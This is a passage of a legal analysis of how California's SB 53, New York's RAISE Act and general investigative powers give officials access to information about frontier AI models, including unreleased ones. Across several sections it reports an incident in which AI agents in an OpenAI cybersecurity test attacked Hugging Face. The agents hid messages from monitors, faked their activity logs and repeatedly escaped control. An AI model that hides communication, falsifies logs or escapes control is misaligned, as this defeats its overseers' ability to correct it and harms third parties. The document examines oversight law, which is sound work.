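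A company that never assesses the risks from its internal use of models has nothing to summarise. It must still explain in its framework how it approaches those risks, and it would break the Act if it promised assessments there and did not make them. How much California learns from the summaries therefore depends on the framework that the company writes for itself.

The Office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. The provision that lets the Office pass incident reports to the Legislature and the Governor does not mention the summaries. The Act also does not settle whether the Office can show them to the attorney general, the only official who can sue over a missing or misleading summary. A court would probably allow that, since the penalty would otherwise be very hard to enforce.

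### Incident reports

The Office's form for reporting a critical safety incident must cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use. A report is due within 15 days of discovery, and an alert about imminent danger is due within 24 hours of discovery.

The Act does not define "discover". If an engineer noticed strange activity on 1 March and an internal review confirmed the cause on 1 April, the report could be due on 16 March or 16 April. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advised companies' lawyers in February 2026 to define "discover" for themselves.

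Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

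Wiener had described the reportable incidents more broadly in his press release, including major cyberattacks and loss of control. Under the final definition, a loss of control that injures no one is reportable only if it also meets one of the other descriptions.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The same article attributes this partly to the law covering incidents outside an evaluation. But the law excludes only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive it.

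One can reasonably argue that the attack was reportable. The agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception that undermines monitoring. It is harder to say whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack and conceal their activity could plausibly do far more damage to a hospital or a power grid. But these agents were apparently trying to get the answers to a test, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the text did not require it.

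Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report, and the Act does not require it to answer follow-up questions, so the state could receive only a three-sentence report.

The Office could even stop receiving those reports, because it can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's. A developer can then comply by following the federal rule, even if that rule does not require it to report anything to California.

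Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office and the attorney general can share them with legislators, the Governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) reported before the law took effect that even legislators may receive redacted versions.

### Penalties without a power to demand documents

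The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, if the developer:

- does not publish or send a compliant document that the Act requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith;
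- does not report a critical safety incident;
- does not follow its own framework.

This list omits the duty to keep unredacted information. The attorney general could argue that a document with unjustified redactions is not "compliant", but the Act sets no separate penalty for deleting the originals.

The penalties are small for these companies. If the developer of the example model missed two quarterly summaries, it would risk at most $2 million, or 0.1 percent of its annual revenue.

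SB 53 gives neither the attorney general nor the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand documents. The attorney general has to use investigative subpoenas under other California law, or sue first and obtain evidence through the court. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as one that trusts companies to manage risks and "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The Act's text supports the first half of that description better than the second, because officials can compare one filing with another, or with press reports, but cannot use the Act to obtain the test results behind a claim.

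Employees can tell the state some of what the filings omit. A developer must not stop "covered employees" from telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act, or punish them for it. The term covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are the most likely to know that a summary left out an alarming result. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

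### What SB 1047 would have added

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have given the attorney general access to developers' unredacted safety documents. It would also have required safety testing, annual audits by outside firms and a means of shutting models down. Both houses passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

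In the redacted weapons test above, the attorney general could have read the missing number and judged whether the company had a good reason to hide it. Under SB 53, the company can decline a simple request to see it. SB 53 also doesn't require audits. A developer must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks, but even California's 2026 laws on AI auditors don't require it to hire an auditor.

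Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have moved state AI policy forward by about two years. These claims are plausible, but access to safety documents would have solved only part of the problem. The attorney general could have learned from OpenAI's full safety plan what precautions the company had promised before the test, but officials would still have needed the logs to find out what the agents did.

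The annual audits might have helped more, because an auditor could have checked whether the company followed its plan. When OpenAI let METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigate the attack, the two agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. They also looked at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. A company is less able to set such limits on an audit required by law.

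### Which duties begin before release

A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a large enough model, but it "deploys" the model only by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Selling access to one hospital would count as deployment. Giving the model to an outsider mainly to help develop or evaluate it does not count, so a company could let a testing firm examine a model for months without deploying it.

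The table applies these definitions to the example model.

| Duty | When it begins | Does it cover the example model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Once the company is a large frontier developer | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Once it is a frontier developer | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Once it is a frontier developer | Yes |
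| Send summaries of internal-use risk | Once it has assessed that risk | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Once an incident involves a frontier model | Yes, if an incident meets the definition |
| Publish a transparency report | On deployment | No |

The start date for incident reports is less certain than it appears in the table. The Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The example model passed that point a third of the way through training, which would be day 30 if training took 90 days at a steady rate. The company could then argue that an accident on day 20 did not yet involve a frontier model. The attorney general could answer that the Act's definition of a developer treats a model as a frontier model from the start of training. The company would be wise to report the accident, but the Act encourages rather than requires reports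 about models below the threshold.

On the default schedule, the company should have sent California about two summaries by now, covering its six months of internal use. If it chose an annual schedule, the state may have received nothing. The public can read the company's framework, but the company does not have to reveal in any document that the model exists.

Suppose an agent running on the model then broke into a French hospital's network. The company would have to report the incident if its loss of control of the model injured a patient. If the hospital restored its systems before anyone was harmed, the company might not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

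California thus has a clearer claim to information about this model than the EU does. The Office of Emergency Services should receive the developer's summaries automatically, whereas the AI Office would first have to connect its questions to a model on sale or to the limits of the AI Act. But if the developer reported only that the risk was low, the AI Office would be much better placed to ask why.

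### The first year

No penalty under SB 53 and no official count of filings had become public by early December 2026. In February, the Office had not yet released its reporting portal and was giving developers contact details to use instead. The portal now accepts both incident reports and internal-use summaries.

The first prominent allegation of an SB 53 violation came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which claimed in February that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The dispute shows that outsiders can use a published framework to check a company's conduct,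 but also that a penalty case might be difficult when the company wrote the rule and can offer its own interpretation.

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her uncertainty is understandable because companies file their quarterly summaries confidentially. A legislator can see whether a company has published a framework, but there is no public record of whether it has sent the summaries.

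Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* describes claims under consumer protection and nuisance law. Neither reports a claim under SB 53.

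According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. The state obtained that figure through an investigation that it accuses OpenAI of obstructing. Many of those events may never have been reportable under SB 53, because the law does not count a loss of control by itself as a reportable incident. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that every major AI lab had faced the same problem.

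Several parties want the reporting rules changed. In August, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. In November, his expert panel recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

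From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from covered employees. The Act does not require either report to cover the internal-use summaries. If developers decided that nothing in 2026 met the definition of a critical safety incident, the Office's first report could be nearly empty despite the attacks that prompted the state's lawsuit.

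## Who can see the unredacted safety documents under New York's RAISE Act?

Under the final RAISE Act, no state official has an express right to read what a developer redacts from its published safety documents. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read almost the whole document on request. A March 2026 amendment removed that right and left developers only a duty to keep the unredacted information for five years. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

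### Which text is the law?

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. When Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December, she complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with legislative leaders, and the law firm Davis Polk says she approved the bill on condition that they passed. The legislature made the changes in a chapter amendment, New York's term for a law that revises a recently passed one. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

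Her December press release, reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, described the agreed changes, not the text she signed. That text was the same as the June bills, S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B, because the amendment, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the act "as proposed in" those bills. The table takes the June and December rules from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

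| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Act signed on 19 December 2025 | Amendment signed on 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety document | Safety and security protocol | Same | Frontier AI framework |
| Who may see it unredacted | Attorney general and homeland security division | Same | No official has a stated right |
| How they obtain it | On request | Same | No procedure |
| What the public version may omit | Trade secrets, confidential information, private data, and details that threaten public safety or that other laws control | Same | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security or that other laws control |
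| How long the developer keeps the unredacted version | While it deploys the model, plus five years | Same | Five years |
| Does "deploy" include the developer's own use? | Yes, with exceptions | Same | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | Same | $1 million, then $3 million |

The December act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. On 27 March she signed the amendment that postponed it, so the right of access may technically have existed for about a week.

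Many summaries still describe the earlier text. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* tells developers to make an unredacted protocol available to the state on request, and Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* names the two agencies. Both also describe an annual independent audit, which neither the June bill nor the final law requires. The audit probably comes from the New York State Senate's first print of the bill, from March 2025, which mentions an "audit report". Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* is meant to describe the final version but still uses the June threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, whereas the final law covers risks to more than 50 people.

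### What the earlier right would have shown

The safety and security protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards and cybersecurity, and detail its procedure for testing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. The developer would have published a redacted copy and sent the same copy to both agencies. If either agency asked for a fuller copy, the developer could have redacted only what federal law required. It could therefore have withheld material from the public because it was a trade secret, but could not have withheld it from the attorney general for that reason alone.

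The right covered the protocol but not the test results. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as they kept the protocol. But the text gave no official a right to read the records. The attorney general could have learned how a company planned to test a model for hacking ability, but would have needed another legal power to find out how the model scored.

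Under the earlier version of the bill, a developer that refused access would have risked a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the attorney general could also have asked a court to order compliance. The final law omits both the right of access and the provision for a court order, though it preserves remedies under other laws.

### What a duty to keep records is worth

The final text does not specify when the five years begin. If they run from publication, a company that publishes a redacted framework in January 2027 could delete the redacted passages in January 2032, even if it still uses the models they describe. Under the earlier text, it would have had to keep its protocol until five years after it stopped deploying the model. The final duty is also narrower, because it covers only information that the developer redacts from a published document, not test results that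 never appeared in any draft of that document.

As in California, failing to keep the information is not on the list of violations for which the attorney general can seek a penalty. The duty to keep it still helps an investigator who can demand documents under another law, because the developer should have them.

The amendment did not transfer the right of access to the new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS). The closest provision requires each large developer to name three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving questions from the office or other government bodies. The Act does not require that person to answer them, so a company could decline to tell the office what it had redacted from its framework.

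### What the DFS office receives

The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul intends it to oversee digital safety more widely, but it will start with large frontier developers, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. Its first employee is Marc Gilman, formerly the chief lawyer and compliance head of the software company Theta Lake. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget contains $10.4 million for the office's computer systems and staff, and that the state has not announced how many people the office will employ.

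The large developers must reimburse the office's costs in "pro rata shares". The Act does not specify whether a share depends on revenue, the number of models or something else. If ten companies divided $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1 million.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). In the disclosure statement they file to register, privately held companies must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company or did so in the previous five years, while publicly traded companies must name only owners of 50 percent or more. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

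As in California, large developers must also send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that DFS guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. Unlike in California, a developer needs the office's agreement to use any other schedule, so the office can refuse a request to report only once a year.

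A developer must give the same details in an incident report as in California, including whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The office learns from a "yes" that a model went wrong inside the company, but the developer does not have to name the model, explain what staff were using it for or attach any logs.

New York's 72-hour reporting period can start before the developer has confirmed an incident, because a reasonable belief that one occurred is enough. Suppose again that an engineer sees strange activity on 1 March and an internal review confirms the cause on 1 April. If the activity alone was enough for a reasonable belief, the report is due by 4 March. If the company had no good reason to suspect an incident until the review ended, it has until 4 April. This standard is clearer than California's undefined "discovery", although a company can still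 argue about what it had reason to believe. According to Infobae, the 24-hour alert for imminent danger does not replace the 72-hour report.

The June text defined an incident more broadly. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would have had a good chance of qualifying. The final law uses California's narrower definition, so New York might not receive a report of a similar attack.

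If the office designates a federal rule as equivalent, developers may eventually report some incidents to federal authorities under that rule instead. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act would still require them to send the office copies at the same time.

The office can pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53, by contrast, leaves open whether the official who sues over a misleading summary can read it. The Act does not limit sharing to New York's own agencies. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

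The public can't obtain incident reports under the state's public records law. The exemption for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to reports under section 1421, but section 1422 requires the summaries. A journalist could argue that the summaries are therefore open to the public. A court would probably reject that argument, because section 1421 requires no such reports and the exemption would have no effect if read literally.

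From January 2028 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. It can also recommend changes to the Act, so it could tell legislators that it needs to see unredacted documents.

### Could the office give itself access by rule?

The office can adopt rules to implement the Act. Under Section 1429, it also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" to promote safety and transparency. The section's examples include information after a critical safety incident and "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office".

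DIGIT could rely on the second example to require unredacted frameworks. Every framework will already be on its developer's website, so requiring developers to submit the same redacted file would achieve little. But the June bill required developers to publish the redacted protocol and also send it to two agencies, so the legislature may again have intended developers to submit only the redacted version.

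Developers could also point out that legislators repealed an express right of access from the Act, and a court might well conclude that DIGIT cannot restore that right by rule. DIGIT could reply that the legislature replaced a fixed right with discretion to decide which reports the office needs, and that the phrase "including but not limited to" before the examples confirms this. Neither argument is clearly stronger.

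The outcome would probably depend on what the rule required. DIGIT has the clearest authority to require follow-up information after an incident, perhaps including activity logs, because the Act explicitly mentions post-incident information. A rule requiring every large developer to file its full framework confidentially would be more open to challenge but still defensible, because the Act already requires that document. A rule letting officials demand any document at any time would be much harder to defend, because section 1429 refers to reporting and publication, which are quite different from producing documents on demand or admitting inspectors.

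A filing rule would also need to address confidentiality. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from public records requests, but not frameworks sent to the office. Developers would reasonably worry that a competitor could request the unredacted file, and DIGIT would have to find another law that protects it.

The disclosure statement may be an easier way for DIGIT to learn about internal models. It must contain "all the information required by the office", in whatever form the office prescribes, so DIGIT could ask how many frontier models the company has trained and which of them its staff use. Because a developer must renew its statement after any material change, it would then have to report each new internal model. A company could object that the items listed in the Act concern its identity, owners and contacts, and that the office can only add questions of the same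 kind. But a short question about models is far less intrusive than a demand for an unredacted framework.

By late November 2026 the office had opened its portal and issued guidance on filing dates. National Law Review mentions no proposed rules on document access or any other subject.

New York has also created a research centre that will help DIGIT review the frameworks. Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University in November, with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. More than 80 scientists will contribute to its work on testing advanced AI systems. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and argues that the RAISE Act will not fill the gap for unreleased models. The Act indeed gives nobody access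 to models for testing, but it partly fills the gap in documents, because the internal-use summaries concern risks from models that may never be released. DIGIT could perhaps share those summaries with the centre by treating it as a government body, since Binghamton is a state university.

### What the attorney general can do

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for the same kinds of failure as in California, but the maximum penalty is higher for later violations than for the first. If the company in the running example missed two quarterly summaries, it would risk $4 million in penalties (0.2 percent of its annual revenue), twice what California could seek.

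The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. The office's own penalty of $1,000 a day would cost the example company $365,000 over a year, less than 0.02 percent of its revenue. The attorney general could probably also sue, because the Act requires the disclosure statement.

The RAISE Act gives the attorney general no power to demand documents before suing. For that, her office must rely on its general power to investigate companies under other New York law.

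Attorney General Letitia James announced a new AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations. She was still hiring lawyers for it in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

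In September, James had asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes. An employee could alert her office to a misleading redaction that officials would otherwise miss. But the final RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, does not protect employees who do this, so workers in New York must rely on other laws if their employer punishes them. The March 2025 version of the bill had a section on employees' rights, but legislators removed it before they passed the bill in June.

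### How "deploy" changed, and the example model

In the June text, a developer deployed a model if it used the model or made it available to others. The definition excluded training or developing "the frontier model", and evaluating that model or other frontier models. A developer could therefore use a model to help debug that model's own training code, or to grade another model's safety tests, without deploying it. But the exception for development covered only the model being used, so a company that used one model to build its successor would apparently have deployed the first one, even if no outsider had access to it.

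The final law uses California's definition, so a developer's own use of a model never counts as deployment.

The example company has used its unreleased model for coding and experiments for six months. The table assumes that the company uses the model partly in New York, that each version of the law is in force, and that training cost more than $100 million, as the June text also required.

| What New York could obtain about the example model | June and December texts | Final text |
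|---|---|---|
| A safety document that covers it | Yes, before staff first use it for ordinary work | Yes, in the company's general framework |
| The unredacted safety document | Yes, on request | No stated right |
| Detailed test records | The company must keep them, but officials have no stated right to them | No general duty to keep them |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
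| Incident reports | Yes, under a wider definition | Yes, under a narrower definition |
| A public transparency report | No such document | No, because the company has not deployed the model |

The amendment both weakened and strengthened the law. Under the earlier text, the attorney general could have read the company's full safety plan, but only by asking for it. The final text gives the state regular information about internal use without a request, although the company writes it and can keep it very short. If a summary says the risk is low, the attorney general has no right to check the methods behind it, as the earlier text would have allowed.

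The company's first summary will probably be due on 30 April 2027, covering the first quarter in which the law is in force. If staff began using the model in June 2026, New York may not learn of its risks until almost eleven months later. The company would not have to name the model in the summary or reveal how capable it is.

All of these duties depend on each model's own connection with New York. If a company trained and ran a model in California and nobody in New York used it, the Act would not cover that model, even if the company had a sales office in Manhattan. A single engineer using the model from Brooklyn might bring it under the Act, which covers models "operating in whole or in part" in the state. The Act does not define "operating", so a company that wanted to be sure the Act did not apply would have to block access from New York.

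Once the model operates there, the company must register even though it has never deployed the model. The office will then add the company to its public list. If none of the models the company sells used more than 10^26 operations, outsiders could infer from the list that it had a more powerful model it was not selling.

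## What can attorneys general and the FTC demand under their general powers?

State attorneys general and the FTC can demand a frontier developer's internal documents and question its staff under oath before suing it. These powers come from older laws on consumer protection, fraud and company records, so they can fill some of the gaps in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The demands can cover a model that was never released, but investigators usually have to connect the model to a possible breach of the law.

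### From subpoena to court order

California's *Government Code section 11180* allows the head of a state department to investigate any subject within the department's jurisdiction. The attorney general heads the Department of Justice, so he can investigate possible breaches of the laws he enforces. *Section 11181* allows him to subpoena documents, objects and witnesses, and to send written questions (interrogatories).

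California's attorney general can demand information without proof of a breach or a pending case. The California Supreme Court's *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) involved a concrete-block maker that had ignored a subpoena in a competition investigation. The court compared the attorney general's power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or to make sure that it is not. It set three conditions: the attorney general must have authority to make the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. A company cannot withhold its records by claiming a privilege against self-incrimination.

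The state still lost the case because its staff had served the company improperly, by handing the papers to a sales manager and an office manager. The Supreme Court annulled a lower court's order fining the company $500 and sending four of its officers to jail until it produced the documents. Under *Government Code section 11184*, the state must now serve an investigative subpoena in the same way as a summons.

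If the attorney general wants testimony from a company, the subpoena must describe the topics with reasonable particularity. The company must then send the people "most qualified" to testify about them. If an AI agent escaped from a test, those would probably be the engineers who ran the test rather than a spokesperson.

A company that objects can refuse to comply and explain why. The attorney general must then ask a superior court to order compliance, and *Government Code section 11187* makes that proceeding the only place to decide whether the objection is valid.

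### New York and Texas

New York's attorney general has two main subpoena powers, under section 63(12) of the Executive Law (New York Executive Law's *General Duties* (2025)) and section 349 of the General Business Law (New York General Business Law's *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026)). Texas's attorney general usually uses a civil investigative demand (Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Civil Investigative Demand* (2025)), and neighbouring sections of the code let the attorney general's staff require sworn reports and examine people under oath.

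| | California | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for a demand | Any subject within the attorney general's jurisdiction | A proposed case over fraud, illegality, or unfair, deceptive or abusive practices | A possible breach of consumer law |
| What it can cover | Documents, objects, testimony and written answers | Documents and testimony | Documents, sworn reports and testimony |
| If the company refuses | Court order, then contempt | Court order | Court order, then contempt |
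| Who else may see the material | Prosecutors and agencies that agree to keep it confidential | Neither section sets a rule | Nobody outside the attorney general's office, unless the company consents or a court allows it |

New York's section 63(12) applies to "repeated" or "persistent" fraud or illegality. It defines fraud to include any deception, concealment or false promise, and it counts conduct as repeated if it affects more than one person, so one false claim on a website that thousands of customers read could be enough. New York judges have also read the subpoena power broadly. In a decision reprinted by Leagle, an appeals court held that subpoenas over misleading magazine renewal notices were within the attorney general's "broad authority".

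Since 17 February 2026, the attorney general has been able to use section 349 to challenge unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, *Businesses Beware*, 2026). A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. As first enacted, the definition expressly counted injury to people other than consumers, but a later amendment deleted those words to match federal law (Hinshaw, *Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices Act*). The deletion matters for AI incidents because Hugging Face and most of the other known victims were organisations, so a developer could argue that no consumer was injured.

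The Executive Law also contains a broader power that does not depend on suspected fraud. The attorney general can use it to inquire into "matters concerning the public peace, public safety and public justice", but she needs the governor's approval and her officers must report on the inquiry every week. Anyone who disobeys a subpoena in such an inquiry without reasonable cause commits a misdemeanor. An inquiry into dangerous internal AI systems would fit the quoted words well.

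In Texas, a civil investigative demand must identify the law that may have been violated and describe the documents with reasonable specificity. The Texas Business and Commerce Code sets a penalty of up to $5,000, up to a year in jail, or both for hiding or destroying material to avoid complying. This could matter in an AI case because activity logs are easy to delete and hard to reconstruct.

Texas also has a more drastic tool called a request to examine. Texas Business Organizations Code's *Authority of Attorney General to Examine Books and Records* requires companies formed or registered in the state to let the attorney general inspect and copy any record he considers necessary for his duties. He sends a written request to a manager, who must grant access "immediately" (Texas Business Organizations Code's *Request to Examine* (2026)). Texas Business Organizations Code's *Authority to Examine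 Management of Entity* (2026) lets him use this power to investigate whether the company has broken its own governing documents or any Texas law, not only consumer protection law.

A manager who refuses the Texas attorney general's demand to inspect company records commits a misdemeanor under the *Criminal Penalty* section of the Texas Business Organizations Code. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Texas Attorney General Maintains Authority to Demand Inspection of Business Records*, the company can also lose its right to do business in Texas, and the attorney general can demand records stored in other states. A developer could not refuse merely because its files were on servers in California.

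### When a safety claim opens internal records

Deception law gives investigators their most direct route to a model that no customer has used. The company in the running example presumably has customers in all three states. Its website might promise that "every model we run has passed our cybersecurity tests", and an employee might then tell New York's attorney general that staff used the unreleased model for two months before anyone finished testing it. Customers may have chosen the company's products because of the promise, so a false promise could be a deceptive practice.

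The attorney general could subpoena a list of the models the company has run since it made the promise, the dates when staff began using them, and the test results. She could also ask for the emails in which managers approved the wording, to find out whether they knew it was false. The unreleased model's records would be relevant because it is one of the models the company runs. She would struggle to justify a demand for its weights because they would not help her establish when the tests finished.

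This argument would fail if the website had promised tests only for the models the company *releases*, because that promise could be true however carelessly the company treated its internal model. The attorney general could still ask about the internal model if the company had used it to test a product, since flaws in the model might make the product's test results misleading. But she would have a much weaker basis for asking about a model that only writes code and runs experiments.

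The attorney general would have even less to go on if the company had said nothing specific. A claim to "take security seriously" is hard to disprove, and silence is even harder to challenge. New York's definition of fraud includes concealment, but she would have to explain why customers needed to know about a model they could not buy. Consumer law by itself therefore gives developers a reason to say little about their internal use of models.

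A privacy promise can also give an investigator grounds to demand the same records. If the company had told customers that it would not train models on their conversations, the investigator could ask what data went into the unreleased model. The model need not have been on sale, because training it on those conversations would have broken the promise.

SB 53 removes much of the advantage developers gain from staying silent, because it requires them to produce a framework and summaries of internal-use risk. Under the reasoning in *Brovelli*, California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, should be able to use his general power to subpoena the full risk assessments behind a summary, even if only to check that it is accurate. This is probably the strongest American route to the example model's records.

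He would still need to know what to ask for. Since the company does not have to reveal that the model exists, he might begin by asking it to identify every frontier model that its staff have used since SB 53 took effect. That question is specific, relevant to the Act and easy to answer, so a court would probably enforce it. A court would be less likely to enforce a demand for every document about every unreleased model.

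From January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to make a similar argument about the RAISE Act. A company that missed two quarterly summaries would have broken the law repeatedly, which section 63(12) covers. Texas's attorney general would have no such filing to check, but he could try a request to examine, since he does not have to start from a public statement.

### Chatbots and children

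Attorneys general first used these powers on AI companies mainly because of harm to users. In 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to 12 AI companies after reports of sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children. The letter could not compel an answer. In January 2026, his office opened an investigation into sexual images people had made with xAI's Grok model, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

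On 12 June 2026, OpenAI received a subpoena from a coalition of 42 attorneys general, sent by New York's office. According to the Wall Street Journal, which saw the document, its subjects include advertising, health data, children and elderly users, company policies, "deep learning models" and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users) (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). The coalition was apparently investigating harm to users, but OpenAI might also have to hand over records about models it never released, because the subpoena asks about deep learning models. How much it would have to hand over depends on the exact wording, which has not become public.

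The Florida attorney general's office went further, opening a criminal investigation in April into ChatGPT's role in a mass shooting at Florida State University. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had knowingly released an unsafe product. That claim depends on the product's release, so it would be hard to apply to a model that a company kept internal.

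### Investigations after the 2026 test incidents

The attack on Hugging Face led attorneys general to investigate what happens inside developers' own test environments. In August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, and colleagues from 14 other states wrote to Altman demanding that OpenAI preserve all records of the incident and stop its internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. It was sensible to ask OpenAI to preserve the records first, since a subpoena can't recover deleted logs.

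Marshall then issued his own subpoena, as *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026) reported on 24 August. His office is examining whether OpenAI broke Alabama's consumer protection laws by failing to secure its products. The Free Press Journal describes the model involved as unreleased, so this is an example of a state using consumer protection law to investigate an internal test.

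OpenAI could object that nobody in Alabama had bought the model and that the four known victims of the test were not its customers in any relevant sense. Marshall could reply that a company selling AI to the public owes its customers adequate safeguards across its whole operation. The objection seems stronger as a defence to a lawsuit than as a reason to withhold documents, because Marshall needs the documents to find out whether he has a case.

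California's investigation has produced the clearest result so far. Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company 47 days later. His office had already opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack when it issued the subpoena, which was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. Bonta said that developers had a responsibility to prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service".

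His complaint describes more than 80 losses of control. Although this is one side's account in a lawsuit, it is good evidence that a general investigation can uncover facts that voluntary disclosure and SB 53's narrow reporting rules miss. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. If it did, even a formal demand may not produce a complete answer quickly.

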